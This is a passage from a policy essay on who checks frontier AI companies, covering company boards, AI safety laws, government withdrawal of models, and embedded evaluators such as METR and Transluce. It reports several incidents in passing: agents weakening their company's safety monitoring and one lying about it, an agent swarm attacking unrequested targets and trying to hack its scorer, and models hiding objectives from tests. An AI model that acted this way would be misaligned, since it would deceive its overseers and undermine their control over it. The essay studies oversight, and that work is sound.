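Anthropic's founders have nearly the same control over general votes as Zuckerberg has at Meta, but they elect only three directors and have to act together. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. It would therefore be harder for one founder to dominate Anthropic than it is for Zuckerberg to dominate Meta. When the founders agree, the difference between the companies is much smaller, consisting of the trust's three secure seats and the disputed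 fourth.

Once most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters. The trust will then be much stronger. But if powerful AI arrives within a few years, the founders will probably still be there when the most important decisions are made.

Strong independent boards also have drawbacks. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could pursue political causes even when this hurt its owner, Unilever. Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever investments. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that these directors could do whatever they wanted and that nobody could easily remove them. This is a fair objection to giving trustees unlimited power over a company, but a weaker one to giving them only the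 power to stop dangerous releases or dismiss a chief executive, because they could not use that power to run the company themselves.

### Whistleblowers and disclosure laws

Boards and regulators can't act on problems they don't know about, and often only employees can tell them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, says the company dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denies that this was the reason. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard his account would have been more hesitant to write to the board.

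California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees from punishment by their company if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, or to people in the company who can investigate it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This puts the burden of proof on the party with most of the evidence. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

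But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If a manager asked an ordinary engineer to insert a secret loyalty into a model, the engineer might not be covered, and a contractor would not be. The people most likely to come across an attempted abuse by accident are among the least protected, though California's general whistleblower law may give them some protection.

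SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. The law probably didn't require OpenAI to report its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, because nobody was injured. The definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied it. OpenAI would have to report such a case only if it decided that the risk had increased enough. The state keeps individual reports confidential, so the public will see at most an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

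The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine could still hurt a company's reputation, but one this small wouldn't deter a leader who expected to gain much from hiding a problem.

The first public test of California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, was inconclusive. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty. The dispute suggests that the law gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because violations of them are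 harder to prove.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. State AI laws may also face resistance from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them.

The European Union has stronger powers. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security, but the law behind the code applies whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.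 For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The Commission is independent of American companies and the American government. But it has had these powers for only four months and doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet, so nobody knows whether it would use them against a company that Washington wanted to protect.

### The government as a check

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. No board or trust has forced a company to do this. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At least one check can therefore take a leading model out of use temporarily, even when the company would lose a lot of money.

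In the same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that no licence is required, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's models is unlikely to regard a request as optional.

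As a check on companies, this system is strong. The government doesn't need a company's money or consent, early access gives it information, and it can enforce its decisions. But as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders can't find out what standard a model has to meet, who decides, or whether the government treats all companies alike.

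Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of a model's dangerous abilities would help attackers. If a government acting purely for safety would withhold the rules 50% of the time, and one using them for political advantage would do so 90% of the time, secrecy is only 1.8 times as likely from the second government, which makes it weak evidence of abuse. But secrecy also leaves the public without good evidence of proper use, and a government that wants to be trusted with control over releases should have to provide some. It could publish the criteria and the appeals procedure while keeping test results secret.

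The government was also not neutral. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by sanctioning the company under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports. When the government withdrew Anthropic's models a few months later, it may have acted because of the models' abilities, this dispute, or both. OpenAI's limited release suggests that Anthropic was not the only target, but the published record isn't enough to establish why the government acted.

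In the surveillance dispute, Anthropic acted as a check on the government. It could refuse the Pentagon's request because it controlled a model the Pentagon wanted. This kind of check is fragile because another supplier might agree to the same request, and the government can punish a company that refuses. It also depends on the company's leaders, whom voters did not choose, having good judgement about which requests to refuse.

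### Who checks the government

The courts have restrained the government to some extent. Anthropic challenged both supply-chain sanctions. In March 2026, a federal judge in California blocked one, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while the case continued. The judges were independent, and at least one ruled against the administration on a matter it cared about.

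Challenging the June withdrawal would have been harder. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control law from the usual rules that let people contest an agency's actions in court. A company could still argue that the government had violated its constitutional rights, but it could not bring the ordinary claim that officials had acted arbitrarily. It would also have a good reason not to sue, because it would need the government's cooperation for its next release. The California judge took 17 days to block the supply-chain sanction. If Anthropic had sued over the withdrawal at once and won as quickly, it would have got its models back only two days sooner.

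Congress has more power than the courts to demand information. One party controlled the presidency and both houses throughout 2026, and the framework remained secret. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, which would test whether legislators can obtain the criteria the administration has withheld. A law requiring disclosure would be more durable, but the president could veto it.

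All of these checks on the government are slow. A court or a committee usually needs weeks or months, which is fast enough to correct an unfair decision about a product release. But a president with exclusive access to a powerful model might be able to do something irreversible sooner. Courts and legislators would therefore have to know about such access before anyone misused it. A rule could, for example, require the government to immediately tell leaders of both parties in Congress whenever it withholds a model from the public but keeps using it.

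## What outside evaluators have been able to confirm

The companies that build powerful AI hold most of the information that boards, courts and legislators would need about it. Outside evaluators could find it out for them by examining a company's models, records and staff and publishing their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators rather than the company. How much this helps depends on what the company lets the evaluators see and how easily it could fool them.

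### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors see more private information, cover more of the company and take less on its word:

| Level | What auditors do | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
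| AAL-1 | Examine mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system has the tested properties, if the company was honest | Best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more private information and assess risks across the company | The company's practices are sound, unless it deceived the auditors carefully | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about systems, procedures and risks | Deception would have been hard, but is possible | Not yet feasible |
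| AAL-4 | Check enough to detect any deception that matters | The company did not seriously deceive the auditors | Not yet feasible |

The deeper audits would draw on a model's internals, training records, computing budgets, governance records and interviews with staff. Their findings would soon go out of date because companies change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues expect some to become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and retire it when those stop being true. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, at regular intervals and after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest.

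An audit's resistance to deception matters most for deciding whom to trust, because a dishonest company will try to pass. If such a company could fool the auditors half the time, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2. As with vetting, a ratio of 11 would require the auditors to catch at least ten of every eleven dishonest companies that tried to pass.

Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would get more work if companies adopted it. But the proposal rates the best current practice at the lowest level, which does not make their employers look good. METR has also been frank about the limits of its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR said at the time that its own practices would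 not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

### Why evaluators moved into the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. And a model may notice it is being tested and behave better than usual.

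Apollo's example is an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was scoring them. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

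Amodei cited the same incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026. He proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He said Anthropic would grant this access at once, whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

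### What the companies granted

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a METR team, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put at six people. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in studying the inside of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms, which can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

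| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Money | No payment, but free use of models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |
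| Ending it | Anthropic can withdraw access | It expires, and a longer one needs OpenAI's agreement |

春夏冬 (2026) makes the comparison with Anthropic's own risk team in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

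Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because an abuse of power would probably involve the newest model before anyone outside had it. Apollo Research has more time, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. The team's access is also limited to an agreed scope.

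Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but did not do what Altman had promised. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. It is too early to call the promise broken, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027. The pilot's limits don't show whether OpenAI means to keep the promise, since a company could reasonably start small even if it did, and a company hoping people would forget the promise could do the same.

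OpenAI's terms are strong in two respects. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, so at least one body with the power to stop a release would know if OpenAI's managers hid something from the public.

### What METR examined at Anthropic

The most thorough published example of such work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which bears on how soon powerful AI might arrive and how few people might control it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a year's work for one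 person. Most of that work happened before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so the assessment is not a full test of the new arrangement.

The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also saw results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

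METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was an index combining many test scores, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

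Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it assumes that METR chose the right analysis.

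METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

### What readers have to take on METR's word

Anthropic had the right to redact any private information in the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

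Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up its research would help its competitors. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can check METR's reasoning about the test scores, but not its conclusion that nothing is likely to slow the acceleration soon.

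METR's conclusions depend on its judgement as well as its honesty, because it had to interpret what it saw. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Other experts would normally test such a judgement by examining the same evidence, but here they can't see it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries about relying on this kind of opaque judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies seldom make precise safety claims that anyone could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If so, more access alone won't guarantee agreement, because two honest teams could read the same files and disagree.

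One solution is to let a few more people read the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask for it, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could read it without publishing the trade secrets, and could hire experts who disagreed with METR to look for mistakes.

The access did reveal something about Anthropic's candour that nobody could have learned by testing its models. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that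 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close and how uncertain it was. That omission is a minor fault, far from a lie. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison and didn't, which counts in its favour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

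### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. The essay appeared a few days after Amodei's proposal, so it doesn't take account of the November assessment.

Gyges's main objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be unable to audit it. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the same standard.

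METR's funding is also less separate from AI companies than it looks. METR takes no cash from them but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and Karnofsky used to run it. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof. In August 2026, METR reported that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. That makes it easier for METR to refuse any one donor, unless many of the donors also have an interest in Anthropic.

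METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. That is true of continuous supervision, but half a person-year of work was enough to usefully answer one question, and small teams have found serious problems in other cases. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI.

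Finally, Gyges points out that Anthropic can make METR leave whenever it likes, so METR has a reason not to upset it. METR has nonetheless publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company probably would not have done. In a review in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and objected to the size, questions and framing of a staff survey the report relied on. In November it disputed the company's account of the warning threshold.

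These criticisms are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic a little. They are weaker evidence that METR would publish a finding that might cost the company billions of dollars, because METR is not known to have had one. The headline result in November was not clearly against Anthropic's interests. Amodei had already warned that research was accelerating, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it might not have minded investors hearing this.

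Even moderate doubt about independence greatly reduces what a favourable report is worth. Suppose that a competent, honest evaluator would clear 95% of safe companies and 10% of dangerous ones, which gives a ratio of 9.5. If there is a 20% chance that the evaluator would clear the company regardless, the ratio falls to

(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2) = 0.96 / 0.28

or about 3.4. An unfavourable report loses nothing, because a captured evaluator wouldn't have written it. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore easier to rely on than its reassurances.

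METR has never presented itself as protecting the public, and has said it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It describes its engagements with AI companies as pilots, and one staff member has argued that companies' reluctance to share information limits this work more than METR's size does. The disagreement with Gyges is mostly over what Amodei said about METR rather than what METR says about itself.

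### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evidence does not support Gyges's claim that this is a malicious lie, but the comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is the legal power of bank examiners. US law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question people under oath, and the bank can't send them away. Their agencies can fine a bank, order it to change its practices and remove its officers. Obstructing an examination is a crime.

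METR has none of these powers, though it can publish and it can leave. Its access comes from an agreement with Anthropic, which negotiates how much METR may reveal. METR does best on one of the four conditions for a working check, knowing what is happening. It has no power to stop anything and no right to stay if Anthropic's leaders resist.

Legal powers don't guarantee a good result. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, while METR publishes its conclusions, so METR's arrangement informs the public better. The strongest arrangement would give evaluators both a bank examiner's right to enter and stay, and METR's freedom to publish.

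Brundage and colleagues recommend that a public body set standards for auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before taking jobs at companies they have examined, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat experiment supports these ideas, since pollution auditors there reported more truthfully after the plants stopped choosing and paying them. Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it, so their arrangement addresses only half of that problem.

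### What tests of behaviour can't show

Additional independent evaluators would still be limited to the methods available. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control, but mostly accept tests of how the model behaves. The paper reviews 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Independent evaluators could not get all the access that the safety claims implicitly required under any of the seven it studies most closely.

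Their central argument is that if a model with a hidden objective behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it, it produces the same results as a model without one. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many tests it comes from. Behavioural tests are much better at showing that a model has a particular ability, because a model that designs a working cyberattack is able to design one. They can also be good enough for claims about bias or robustness to specified changes.

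By this argument, clean tests can't prove the absence of a hidden objective, but they may still be some evidence, because a model might not recognise some of the tests. If models with hidden objectives revealed them in 30% of audits, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That is far below 11, and it will probably fall as models get better at recognising tests.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. They cite experiments in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If the probe worked as well elsewhere, an honest answer would be 20 to 99 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged. That would be far stronger evidence than any behavioural test of honesty provides. But the probe needs access to the model's internals and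 known examples of deception, and a model that answers one question honestly could still have a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for studying models' internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

The judgement of what evaluators can obtain was based on agreements from 2024 and 2025. The arrangements of autumn 2026 go further, particularly in showing outsiders unreleased models and their unedited reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning makes it harder for the model to hide a plan, but only if the plan appears there. Apollo intends to check whether reasoning that reveals such a plan would be detectable at OpenAI.

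### Which claims evaluators can support

Outside evaluators are most useful for claims about things that already exist and that they can examine directly:

| Claim | What evaluators could examine | How strong the evidence could be now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can do something dangerous | Its performance on tests | Strong if it succeeds, weaker if it fails |
| The company's monitoring works | Attempts to get past it | Strong if they succeed, moderate if good attempts fail |
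| The company followed its written procedures | Records and interviews | Moderate, if the company didn't choose the records |
| A public statement matches what the company knew | Private documents | Strong for the documents they see |
| The model has no hidden objective | Behaviour, training data and internals | Weak to moderate |
| Leaders would not abuse greater power | Almost nothing direct | Very weak |

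The last claim matters most for deciding who should control powerful AI. An evaluator who finds that a company tests its models carefully learns little about what its chief executive would do with a model that could help seize a country. An honest leader would want careful tests, but so would a dishonest one, because a disobedient model would be useless for taking power. Their companies' safety records could therefore look identical.

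If companies let them, evaluators could check who has used the most capable models and for what, whether anyone has a copy without guardrails, and whether a leader has ordered changes to the rules that models follow. These checks would bear more directly on whether the people who control the models can be trusted. Most of the published autumn projects are about whether models behave well, not how leaders use them. Amodei's proposal to have evaluators verify a company's commitments and report incidents could include such checks, but his description doesn't mention them.

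Every leader has a stronger reason to behave well when evaluators would report an abuse. This makes the public safer, but it also makes good conduct in front of evaluators weaker evidence of a leader's character.

Admitting evaluators is not strong evidence of a leader's good intentions while the leader can revoke their access. A leader with bad intentions can admit them now, benefit from the good publicity and remove them later. Removing them would at least be an obvious warning, since honest companies would seldom have a good reason to do it, but the warning would be useful only if somebody could still stop the leader by then.
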